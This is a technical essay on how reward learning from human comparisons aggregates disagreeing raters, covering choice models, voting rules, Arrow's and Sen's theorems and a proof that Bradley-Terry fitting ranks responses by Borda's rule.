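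The mistake is assuming that errors are independent. If the commuter is in the mood for a bus today, the utility of both buses rises. A clone of a language model's response, such as a paraphrase, causes the same problem. One remedy is to let the errors of similar options be correlated, as Thurstone's normal errors allow, but this requires estimating the correlations, and the simple formula no longer applies.

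Pairwise comparisons alone wouldn't reveal this problem. The commuter chooses each option half the time in all three pairings, and Bradley-Terry with equal scores fits this perfectly. The model's prediction is wrong only when all three options are available at once.

### Raters of two types

Luce's independence can also fail for a population even when it holds for every person in it. Suppose half of all commuters prefer the car, with strengths of 9 for the car and 1 for each bus, and the other half have strengths of 1 for the car and 9 for each bus. With only the red bus available, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second choose the car, so its share is 50%. With a second bus, the car's shares in the two groups are 9/11 and 1/19, which average to 44%, and each bus gets 28%. The population's odds between the car and the red bus have moved from 1 to about 1.5, although nobody's own odds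 have changed. Most of the second bus's riders come from the red bus, because people who like one bus also tend to like the other.

Mixed populations can also make the model wrong about pairwise comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply, so if the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. This can fail for the two groups of raters in the medicine example if they make some errors. For the sixty, let A, B and C have strengths of 100, 10 and 1. For the forty, let B, C and A have those strengths. In the pooled answers, A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 91% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives A a 92% chance of beating C, but A beats C in only 63% of the pooled answers.

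Other curves would have the same problem as the logistic. Fang and colleagues explain that in any model where the outcome depends on the gap between two scores, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Thurstone's model would therefore fail here too, as would any single-score model when majorities form a cycle.

A mixture model gives each type of rater its own set of scores and estimates the size of each type. This would describe both of these populations correctly, but the types are difficult to recover from pooled data. With three options there are only three pairwise win rates, while a two-type mixture has five unknowns: two score gaps for each type and the share of raters in the first. With five options there are ten win rates and nine unknowns. This matches a theorem that Fang and colleagues attribute to Zhang and co-authors (2022).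 Under the theorem, data on every pair are enough to recover almost any two-type mixture when there are at least five options.

Full rankings contain more information, but even they can be insufficient. For mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, Zhao and co-authors showed in 2016 that recovery can fail once the number of types reaches (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of options. With three responses to a medical question, it can fail with only two types. A developer can do better by recording which rater gave which answer, because one person's answers to many questions presumably come from the same type. Some public datasets don't contain this information (see the first section).

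Other models replace a few distinct types with a continuous range of tastes. Factor models describe each option by a short list of numbers, and each rater by another. Truong's *Human Preference Models* presents the ideal point model, in which these numbers are positions in a space and people tend to choose the option nearest to them. The red and blue buses occupy almost the same position, so anyone close to one is close to the other, and the model doesn't treat them as unrelated alternatives. Truong says such a model can sometimes learn preferences faster than one that uses the options' listed attributes. However, the designer has to choose how to measure distance, and people's tastes may not fit this geometry.

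Mixture and factor models describe a population with differing preferences more accurately than a single set of scores does. The developer still needs a way to choose a response for the whole population, because the types still disagree when each has its own scores.

### Voting as estimation

One can also estimate the true ranking directly instead of estimating scores. If voters order every pair correctly with the same probability p, as Condorcet assumed, the probability of a set of votes is a product with one factor of p for every pairwise judgment that agrees with the true ranking and one factor of 1 − p for every judgment that disagrees. As long as p is above one half, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgments, whatever the exact value of p.

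The hundred raters in the medicine example make 300 pairwise judgments. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 220 of them, because 60 raters put A over B, 60 put A over C and all 100 put B over C. The ranking B, A, C agrees with 200, and B, C, A with 180. The maximum-likelihood ranking is therefore A, B, C. If the majorities had formed a cycle, the same count would still produce an answer by overruling as few judgments as possible.

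Condorcet worked out only the cases of two and three options. John Kemeny proposed the general rule in 1959 as a way to find the ranking closest to the votes, and in 1988 Peyton Young showed that it solves Condorcet's problem for any number of options. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* studies when these two justifications, finding the most likely truth and finding the nearest consensus, lead to the same rule.

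In Condorcet's model, a voter compares any two options correctly with the same probability p, so the voter is as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options' scores grows. Later researchers have studied versions of Condorcet's model in which p rises with the distance between two options in the true ranking.

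Kemeny's rule is also much harder to compute. There are 6 possible rankings of three options, about 3.6 million of ten and over two quintillion of twenty. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large input, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Software can still solve many practical cases, particularly if the voters mostly agree. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores avoids this difficulty because the log-likelihood has a single peak, which a method that keeps climbing will reach.

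Conitzer and Sandholm's results on Borda and Bucklin are part of the wider classification of common voting rules in the table. Without their requirement that voters err independently, every rule would count as a maximum-likelihood estimate, because one can define the noise so that the rule is never wrong. Copeland's rule ranks options by majority contests won minus contests lost, and maximin ranks them by their weakest result in any contest.

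| Rule | Can be the likeliest winner | Can be the likeliest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and other points rules | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | No | No |

Their proofs of the negative results use a simple test. If an option is the likeliest winner given each of two batches of votes, it must also be the likeliest given both together, because the likelihoods of independent votes multiply. Instant runoff fails this test. Suppose that in the first batch six voters rank three candidates Q, P, R, four rank them P, Q, R, and three rank them R, P, Q. R has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and P then beats Q by 7 to 6. The second batch is the same with Q and R swapped, so P wins again. In the combined votes, Q and R have nine first places each and P has eight, so P is eliminated first.

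A rule that fails this test is a poor choice when the goal is to find a fact, such as the correct dose. The failure matters much less if raters want different things. Passing the test isn't strong evidence for a rule. For example, the noise model that justifies instant runoff uses a series of penalties, each much smaller than the one before, and appears to have been designed only to reproduce the rule. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are.

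### Which algorithms find the right ranking

Researchers have invented many algorithms for turning comparisons into a ranking, often without knowing how the algorithms relate to one another. Shivani Agarwal's project at the University of Pennsylvania starts from this problem, and Rajkumar and Agarwal addressed part of it in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014). They assumed that each pair has a fixed win probability and that comparisons are independent random draws. Then they asked which algorithms converge, as the data grow, to the ranking least likely to disagree with a new comparison.

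One of the algorithms is rank centrality, a relative of the PageRank method for web search. It uses a random walk between options, in which the probability of stepping from A to B is proportional to B's chance of beating A. If Bradley-Terry holds, the long-run share of time spent at each option is proportional to the option's strength. At those proportions, the flows from A to B and from B to A are both proportional to w_A × w_B / (w_A + w_B), where w_A and w_B are the strengths, so they cancel and the proportions don't change. Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that rank centrality and a least-squares method called HodgeRank both find the best ranking under the Bradley-Terry assumption.

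More surprisingly, they show that fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood finds the best ranking under a weaker condition, called low noise, even when the model is false. A version of the Borda count does too. Low noise means that whenever one option beats another more often than not, it also has the higher average win rate against all the options. It makes sense that both methods need this condition, given the chess example. When every pair has played equally often, the maximum-likelihood scores rank the players by total wins, as Borda does.

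The medicine example violates the low-noise condition, because A beats B by 60 to 40 but has a lower average win rate. More data would only make the fit more likely to rank B first, while Kemeny's rule ranks A first. Rajkumar and Agarwal also designed an algorithm that works under a weaker condition than low noise. It is based on the support vector machine, a standard classification method.

When the Bradley-Terry model is true, estimating the scores can take quite little data. Fang and colleagues report that maximum likelihood can estimate the scores of all n options accurately if each pair has a probability of around (log n)/n of being compared, which is about the level at which the comparisons connect all the options. For 10,000 options, that is on the order of 50,000 of the 50 million pairs. These results ignore constant factors, and many assume that pairs are selected at random, whereas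 real comparisons often cluster. Tennis players, for example, mostly play others of their own era.

### Choosing the next comparison

Human judgments cost money, so it helps to collect them on the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that one comparison provides about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. This is highest, at 0.25, when the options are evenly matched, and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. One comparison between evenly matched options therefore provides about as much information as 25 comparisons at p = 0.99.

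In the chess example, the ten games between X and Y contribute about 2.45 units of information about the gap between them. Their games against Z contribute another 1.04 indirectly, for a total of 3.49. The standard error is one divided by the square root of this total, or 0.54. The estimated gap between X and Y is only 0.28, so after thirty games it is still unclear who is better. Halving the standard error requires four times the information, which would take another 90 games if spread evenly over the three pairings, but only about 43 if X and Y played all of them.

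With many options, the designer must decide which uncertainty to reduce. Stanford's textbook covers three standard criteria. A-optimal designs minimise the average variance of the estimates, D-optimal designs minimise the volume of the region in which all the true scores plausibly lie, and E-optimal designs minimise the variance of the combination of scores that is hardest to estimate. Under the D-optimal criterion, the best next game is the one with the largest product of the information in the game and the current variance of the gap. X against Y ranks slightly above Y against Z. An even match that has already been played hundreds of times would rank low, because the variance of the gap would be small.

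These calculations are only as accurate as the model and the estimated scores they use. The estimates are unreliable at the beginning, when choosing pairs well would help most. Standard theory also assumes that pairs are selected independently of the options' scores, and a designer who seeks out close matches violates this assumption. In addition, the pairs that are most informative in theory are the hardest for raters to tell apart, and people may be unable to perceive very small differences in utility.

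The formula also assumes that all raters share the same scores. In the medicine example, A and B have the closest scores in the pooled fit, so the formula would choose that pair for the next questions. But every rater already has a firm opinion about that pair, and further questions would only confirm that they disagree.

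## Impossibility theorems for combining rankings

When raters' preferences really differ, the designer has to choose an aggregation rule. An obvious approach is to list the properties any fair rule should have and look for a rule that has them all. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that for one short and reasonable list, no such rule exists. This and related theorems limit what a rule can do, but some writers on AI have wrongly taken them to show that no system can be aligned with everybody.

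### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose a third of the raters rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but whichever option the designer picks, two thirds of the raters prefer the same alternative to it.

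A reward model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons overall. It then predicts an even split for every pair, although the raters split two to one.

With three raters and three options there are 216 possible profiles, and 12 of them contain a cycle. If all profiles are equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of raters and options grow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. Real raters share many tastes, so the assumption is unlikely to hold.

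### What Arrow proved

Arrow considered rules that take every rater's ranking of a fixed set of options and return a group ranking, which may contain ties. He set five conditions:

- Any profile: the rule must give a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Transitive result: the group's ranking must cover every pair of options and be consistent. If A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A must be at least as high as C.
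- Unanimity: if every rater prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
- Arrow's independence: the group's order of A and B must depend only on how each rater orders A and B. If every rater orders those two the same way in two profiles, the group must too.
- No dictator: there must be no rater whose preferences the group follows in every profile, whatever the others want.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite group of at least two raters. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two options. With three or more, majority voting on each pair fails only the second condition, because the results can form a cycle. A rule that always copies one rater's ranking fails only the last condition.

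### The proof

The proof below follows *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) and shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. For simplicity, we assume that no rater is indifferent between two options.

1. Suppose every rater puts B either first or last. Then the group must also put B first or last. If it didn't, there would be two other options, say A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C in the group's ranking. Now let every rater who prefers A to C move C to just above A. Since B is at one end of every ranking, this doesn't change anyone's order of A and B, or of B and C. By independence, the group still has A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it has A at least as high as C. But every rater now prefers C to A, and unanimity requires the group to do the same, which is a contradiction.

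2. Start with a profile in which every rater puts B last. By unanimity, the group puts B last too. Now go through the raters one at a time, moving B from the bottom of each ranking to the top. Once everyone has B first, so does the group. By step 1, B is never in the middle of the group's ranking along the way, so one rater's switch must move it from last to first. Call this person the pivotal rater.

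3. The pivotal rater decides the group's order of any pair that doesn't include B, such as A and C. Suppose this rater prefers A to C, and place B between them in their ranking. Leave B first for the raters who switched earlier and last for those who haven't switched yet. The others can order A and C however they like. The table shows the three profiles.

| Profile | Raters who switched earlier | Pivotal rater | Remaining raters | Group |
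|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pivotal switch | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| After the pivotal switch | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test profile | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

In the test profile, every rater orders A and B as they did just before the pivotal switch. The group ranked B last at that point, so it must rank A above B in the test profile too. Every rater also orders B and C as they did just after the switch, when the group ranked B first, so the group must rank B above C. It therefore ranks A above C, as the pivotal rater does. By independence, B's position doesn't affect the group's order of A and C, so the group follows the pivotal rater on this pair in every profile.

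4. The pairs that include B remain, such as A and B. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with C in place of B identifies a rater who decides the order of A and B. This has to be the same pivotal rater. In step 2, the group's order of A and B reversed when only the pivotal rater changed their ranking, which couldn't have happened if someone else decided that order. The same argument works for every other pair that includes B, so the pivotal rater is a dictator.

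Every step of the proof uses independence, which lets us move one option around in people's rankings without affecting how the group orders the others. Many ways around the theorem therefore weaken this condition.

### Borda's rule and two kinds of independence

Borda's rule violates Arrow's independence condition in the medicine example, where sixty raters rank the responses A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 140 points to 120 when the refusal (C) is on the list, but A beats B by 60 to 40 when it is removed.

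Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, so strictly speaking we can't test his condition by removing C. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, instead treats an absent option as one that every rater puts last. If the forty move C to the bottom, their ranking becomes B, A, C. A now gets 160 points and B still gets 140, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The effect of C's position also gives raters a reason to misreport. Forty people who really rank the options B, A, C could make B win by claiming to prefer C to A. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner and has three or more possible winners is open to some manipulation.

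Arrow's independence is easy to confuse with Luce's because both are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Luce's is an assumption about how people choose, and a researcher can test it by offering people a choice between two options with and without a third. Arrow's is a requirement on an aggregation rule that involves comparing two profiles over the same options, and a researcher can check it from the rule alone.

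Luce's independence and Arrow's independence don't imply each other. Even if every rater's choices satisfy Luce's condition, Borda's rule can still violate Arrow's. Commuters who choose between a car and two identical buses violate Luce's condition, but a majority vote between the car and the red bus still depends only on how each commuter orders those two. If Luce's condition fails, a statistician can fit a better model of choice, but that won't change whether the rule for combining preferences satisfies Arrow's condition.

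### Ways out and what they cost

Relaxing the requirement that the result be transitive doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if strict preferences have to be transitive but ties don't, the other conditions still lead to an oligarchy, a group of raters who decide together and can each veto the others. If all hundred raters in the medicine example had a veto, the group would rank B above C but tie A with both. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings has to weaken Arrow's independence condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

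Another approach is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every profile. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting works well when people disagree along a single line. A profile is single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that every rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Tax rates are a natural example. In the medicine example, the line could run from the most cautious response to the least, in the order C, B, A. The sixty raters have their peak at A and the forty at B.

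Majorities can't form a cycle when preferences are single-peaked, and the winner is the median rater's favourite. If we line up the hundred raters by their favourite option, the two in the middle both favour A, so A wins. In the earlier cycle, no ordering of the options makes the preferences single-peaked, because each option is some group's last choice. Single-peaked raters never rank the middle of three options last.

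Choosing the median works only if the raters' preferences fit on a line. There is little reason to expect this, because responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution all at once. Discussion between raters might help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes opinion polls in which participants deliberate first, and the evidence from them is consistent with discussion making preferences more single-peaked. The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. It would pick A even if the sixty hardly cared and the forty cared a great deal.

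Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is stricter than it needs to be. Its main justification is that it prevents spoilers, which he illustrates with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40% because Rubio splits the vote against him, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump.

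Maskin's weaker condition lets the group's order of two options also depend on how many other options each rater places between them. No voter in his example puts Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so moving Rubio to the bottom of every ranking still can't change how the group orders the other two. In the medicine example, however, the forty put C between B and A, so the weaker condition allows the winner to change when they move C to the bottom.

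He allows this because the number of options in between contains information about strength of preference. If an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the options, the expected gap in utility between two of them is larger when a third lies between them. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only rule that handles any profile, varies continuously with the profile, and meets the weaker condition along with four milder ones: it treats all raters alike, treats all options alike, responds positively when an option gains support, and preserves the top option when it merges groups that have reached the same strict ranking. His proof assumes a continuum of raters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in preferences shouldn't have too large an effect.

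This is a strong argument for Borda's rule only if Maskin weakens independence in the right way. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens it differently and arrives at another method. That method respects majority preferences except for the narrowest ones in a cycle, so it would pick A in the medicine example.

Another drawback of Borda's rule is that a designer can change whether A or B wins by adding responses that some raters place between them. The inference about strength of preference is also unreliable when the option in between is a clone. Someone who ranks A first, a paraphrase of A second and B third may only slightly prefer A to B.

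Another possibility is to use cardinal utilities instead of rankings. Amartya Sen argued that a planner assessing social welfare can be justified in comparing how much different people gain or lose. A rule that adds up utilities always produces a transitive ranking, and its order of A and B depends only on people's utilities for A and B. Arrow rejected this approach because he thought comparing utilities between people was meaningless. Maskin adds a practical problem. We can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice, but there is no similar test for how strong the preference is. Choices between gambles do yield numbers, but these partly measure attitudes to risk. People can also gain by exaggerating, even with only two options. For example, a rater whose honest scores are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B does better by reporting 1 and 0.

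A common way to make people's scales comparable is to set everyone's best option to 1 and their worst to 0, but this makes the result depend on C again. The first set of utilities in the medicine example is already on this scale, and B wins by 94 to 60. If we remove C and rescale, B's value for the sixty falls from 0.9 to 0, and A wins by 60 to 40.

A rule can also return a lottery over the options instead of a ranking. In the three-way cycle, giving each option a one-in-three chance treats the groups equally. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule satisfying Arrow's conditions. Those conditions have to be restated for people who compare lotteries, so the result doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem.

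The drawback of a lottery is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already respond randomly, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question will leave out one side's considerations. But a random answer about the correct dose of a medicine would be hard to defend. A lottery doesn't necessarily help a minority either. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the forty raters who like A least would get A every time.

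### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Sen published an impossibility theorem about individual rights. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

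Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it must rank above nobody reading it, and Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so unanimity requires the opposite order and creates a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every profile, avoid cycles, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide between a pair of options. Arrow's independence isn't one of his conditions, so weakening it doesn't avoid the impossibility.

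The paradox arises because each man has a preference about what the other reads. Stanford calls such preferences nosy and says they are very common in judgments of AI systems. One rater might reject bomb-making instructions because they don't want anyone to have them, and another only because they don't want them themselves, but both would give the same answer in a pairwise comparison.

One solution is to ignore nosy preferences and let users control what they see. In the medicine example, the sixty could turn warnings off and the forty could keep them on. This seems reasonable if only the user is at risk, but not for bomb-making instructions, where other people have good reason to care what the user sees. Some critics of Sen's theorem instead dispute how he defines a right.

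### What the theorems imply for AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically. He concluded from Sen's that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, because a democratically trained model will always violate some of its users' private ethical preferences. He recommended that developers disclose the rules they use to combine raters' judgments, and that they build models for specific groups instead of one model for everyone.

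The case for disclosure is good, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if the output with the most first places is chosen, but under instant runoff output 3 is eliminated and output 1 beats output 2 by 55% to 45%. Two companies could therefore collect identical judgments and train different models, and an auditor would need to know how each company combined the rankings to understand why.

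The argument that universal alignment is impossible has more serious problems. Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule treat all raters alike, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every rule treats raters unequally. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions also omits the requirement that the rule handle any profile. Without that requirement the theorem is false, because majority voting on single-peaked profiles can meet the other four conditions.

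Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't produce a paradox. It has two raters and three possible statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting each rater's rights would put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. But this result also respects the only preference both raters share, which is for 3 over 1.

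It is also unclear what the private choice is in this example. Prude and Lewd each have a claim to decide what they read, but if a chatbot gives everyone the same statement about a party, neither rater has a special claim to choose it. If the chatbot can give different users different responses, each user can control their own. That control conflicts with unanimity only if users have certain nosy preferences about the responses others get. Sen's theorem guarantees that some such combination of preferences exists, but a real population may not have one, so it doesn't follow that a model will *always* violate someone's private preferences.

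Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that basing decisions on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the properties a rule should have depend on the decision. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, construct training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so a developer can choose which of these properties to satisfy and which to give up.

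The theorems also don't show that any particular compromise is bad. Someone who objects to choosing B in the medicine example because 60% of raters prefer A is making a value judgment, which Arrow's theorem doesn't settle.

RLHF doesn't meet all of Arrow's conditions. The table compares these conditions with the usual RLHF procedure, in which the developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons.

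| Premise of Arrow's theorem | Usual RLHF |
|---|---|
| At least three options | Met, since the number of possible responses is practically unlimited |
| Any profile | Partly met: the developer can fit scores to conflicting comparisons, but raters don't rank every response |
| Transitive result | Met, because each response has a single score |
| No dictator | Normally met, although one rater often supplies all the comparisons for a prompt |
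| Unanimity | Met if each response has its own score, but not always if responses share parameters |
| Arrow's independence | Not met, because scores depend on which other responses are in the comparisons |

Dai and Fleisig restate several voting conditions for RLHF so that they also cover responses and people outside the training data. They intend their version of the Condorcet condition to capture majority preference, but it compares average utilities. With the utilities used above, B has the higher average even though 60% of raters prefer A.

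RLHF already gives up Arrow's independence condition, so Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent it from meeting the others. This makes its failures of unanimity more worrying, because many voting rules that give up independence still respect unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and co-authors that these failures can occur when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of a response's features. The proof covers a broad family of training objectives, including Bradley-Terry.

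For example, suppose a reward model can only use length, and raters compare responses of 100, 120 and 1,000 words. Every rater likes the 120-word response best and the 1,000-word one least. The model must favour either longer or shorter responses throughout. The two comparisons with the 1,000-word response dominate the fit, so the model favours shorter responses and scores the 100-word response above the 120-word one that every rater prefers. Real reward models use far more features, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy found the same kind of failure in richer models.

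## The voting rule inside reward learning

When raters disagree, an idealised Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda's rule. The proof shows that this result depends on which responses the developer asks raters to compare. Real reward models must also score every response with a single formula, so the best fit can reverse a preference that every rater shares.

### The proof

For a single prompt, suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. Let D(y) be response y's share of the pool, and p(y, z) the share of raters who prefer y to z. The proof relies on two idealisations, that there are enough comparisons to determine every p(y, z) exactly and that each response has its own score r(y), which can take any value.

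The Bradley-Terry model gives y a chance of σ(r(y) − r(z)) of beating z, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Maximum likelihood minimises the loss

L = − Σ D(y) · D(z) · p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of responses. Changing r(y) only affects the pairs that contain y. For the pair y and z, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is D(y) · D(z) times

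σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z),

which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero for each y. Dividing by D(y) gives

Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · p(y, z).

The right side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against a response drawn from the pool. The left side is the win rate the model predicts against the same pool. If y itself is drawn, both sides count it as half a win. Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with score t. Each term σ(t − r(z)) increases with t, so f does too. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), Borda scores and fitted scores rank responses in the same order.

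The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum, but not that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can guarantee a finite minimum by penalising large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with this penalty, the actual average win rate equals the predicted one plus a multiple of the score. That sum also increases with the score, so the ranking still matches Borda's.

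Halpern and colleagues note that Zermelo, who first matched predicted and actual win rates, assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true, as did those who rediscovered or restated his condition over the next half-century. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the theorem for RLHF. They describe the problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the training data, such as which group the rater belongs to. They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, to distinguish responses that divide raters from those that everybody finds mediocre.

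### The fit for the hundred raters

In the medicine example, sixty raters rank the responses in the order A (no warning), B (warning), C (refusal), and forty rank them B, C, A. If raters compare each pair equally often and we fix A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B must rank first because its Borda score, 70%, is the highest.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Win rate in the fitted model |
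|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Average win rates are the same in both columns, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. But the fitted model reverses the majority preference between A and B. All the raters prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, and a model with one score per response can reflect that difference only by scoring B above A.

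The ranking also depends on the pool of responses that the developer samples. If we count a response drawn against itself as half a win, B's Borda score exceeds A's by half of C's share of the pool, minus 0.1. B therefore ranks first only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool. A developer whose starting model rarely refuses would rank A above B from the same hundred people's preferences.

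Choosing comparisons for how informative they are can have the same effect. The standard formula favours comparing A with B, and A ranks first once raters compare those two more than twice as often as they compare either with C.

### From the scores to the trained model

The developer next trains the language model to score well without drifting too far from the starting model. If training finds the exact optimum, Halpern and colleagues give the result as

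new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(β · r(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. The ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability therefore increases with its score. By the theorem, these ratios put the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

DPO leads to the same result without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces r(y) with (1/β) times the logarithm of that probability ratio. If the language model can represent any probability distribution, scores and probabilities correspond one to one, up to a constant added to all the scores, which cancels in comparisons. Minimising the DPO loss over probabilities is therefore equivalent to minimising the original loss over scores.

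Stanford's chapter on aggregation makes the stronger claim that under DPO the probability ratio is *proportional* to the Borda score. This can't be right in general, because the ratio depends on β and the Borda score doesn't. The table shows the results for the medicine example if the starting model gives the three responses equally often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
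| If ratios were proportional to Borda scores | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Optimum with β = 5 | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |

The chapter's derivation sets an average of logistic functions equal to the Borda score, which supports the claim about order but not the claim about proportions. If proportionality held, a response with a slightly higher Borda score would become only slightly more common, but with a weak penalty B becomes almost the only response produced.

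Even the claim about order applies only to the ratios, not to the final probabilities. Suppose raters still compare the three responses equally often, but the starting model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time and B 16%. B's probability grows by a larger factor than A's, but A is still far more common.

The proof of the link to Borda works for any pool of responses, as long as the same pool defines the Borda score, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. The Stanford chapter is therefore stricter than necessary in requiring a correct Bradley-Terry model and pairs sampled from the starting model. The two responses in each pair must be independent draws, though. Otherwise each response faces its own set of opponents, so there is no longer a single function f and the last step of the proof fails. In chess, for example,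 a player who wins 80% of games against beginners may deserve a lower score than one who wins half against champions.

If the Bradley-Terry model is true for the pooled raters, the sampling matters much less, because the fit recovers the true scores from any set of comparisons that connects all the responses. Ranking by those scores agrees with Borda's rule for every pool. So either independent sampling or a correct model is enough to give Borda's order, but even both together don't imply proportionality.

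The chapter is right that it matters who rates which pairs. If the sixty answered most of the questions about A and B while the forty answered most of those about A and C, the data would not describe any single population of raters.

### Labels decided by majority vote

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. An and Du describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, but relabeling the data this way changes the rule without changing the loss. If many people judge each pair, every p(y, z) in the proof becomes 1 or 0, depending on which response the majority prefers. A response's average win rate is then the share of other responses it beats by majority, so the fit ranks responses by Copeland's rule.

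In the medicine example, A wins two majority contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first. A never loses under these labels, so the developer must penalize large scores to keep the fitted scores finite.

Small panels behave like a mix of the two rules. Suppose the developer picks the panel for each pair at random from the hundred raters. A panel of three prefers A to B about 65% of the time, and A to C equally often. A's average win rate is then 65% and B's is 68%, so B still leads. With panels of five, A leads with 68% to B's 66%. Increasing the panel from three people to five therefore changes which answer the model learns to give, even though it looks like a routine improvement in data quality.

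Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately use majority votes because they treat disagreement between raters as noise. That makes sense if raters disagree because some of them make mistakes. But if they have different preferences, a majority vote discards the size of the majority, so a 51 to 49 split counts the same as 99 to 1.

### Paraphrases that change the ranking

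Borda's rule is sensitive to clones. Suppose we replace C, the refusal in the medicine example, with a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, the answer with a warning, and the rankings stay the same. With only A and B to compare, the fit puts B 0.41 below A. Adding the paraphrase puts B 0.31 above A, although it adds no information about whether people want a warning.

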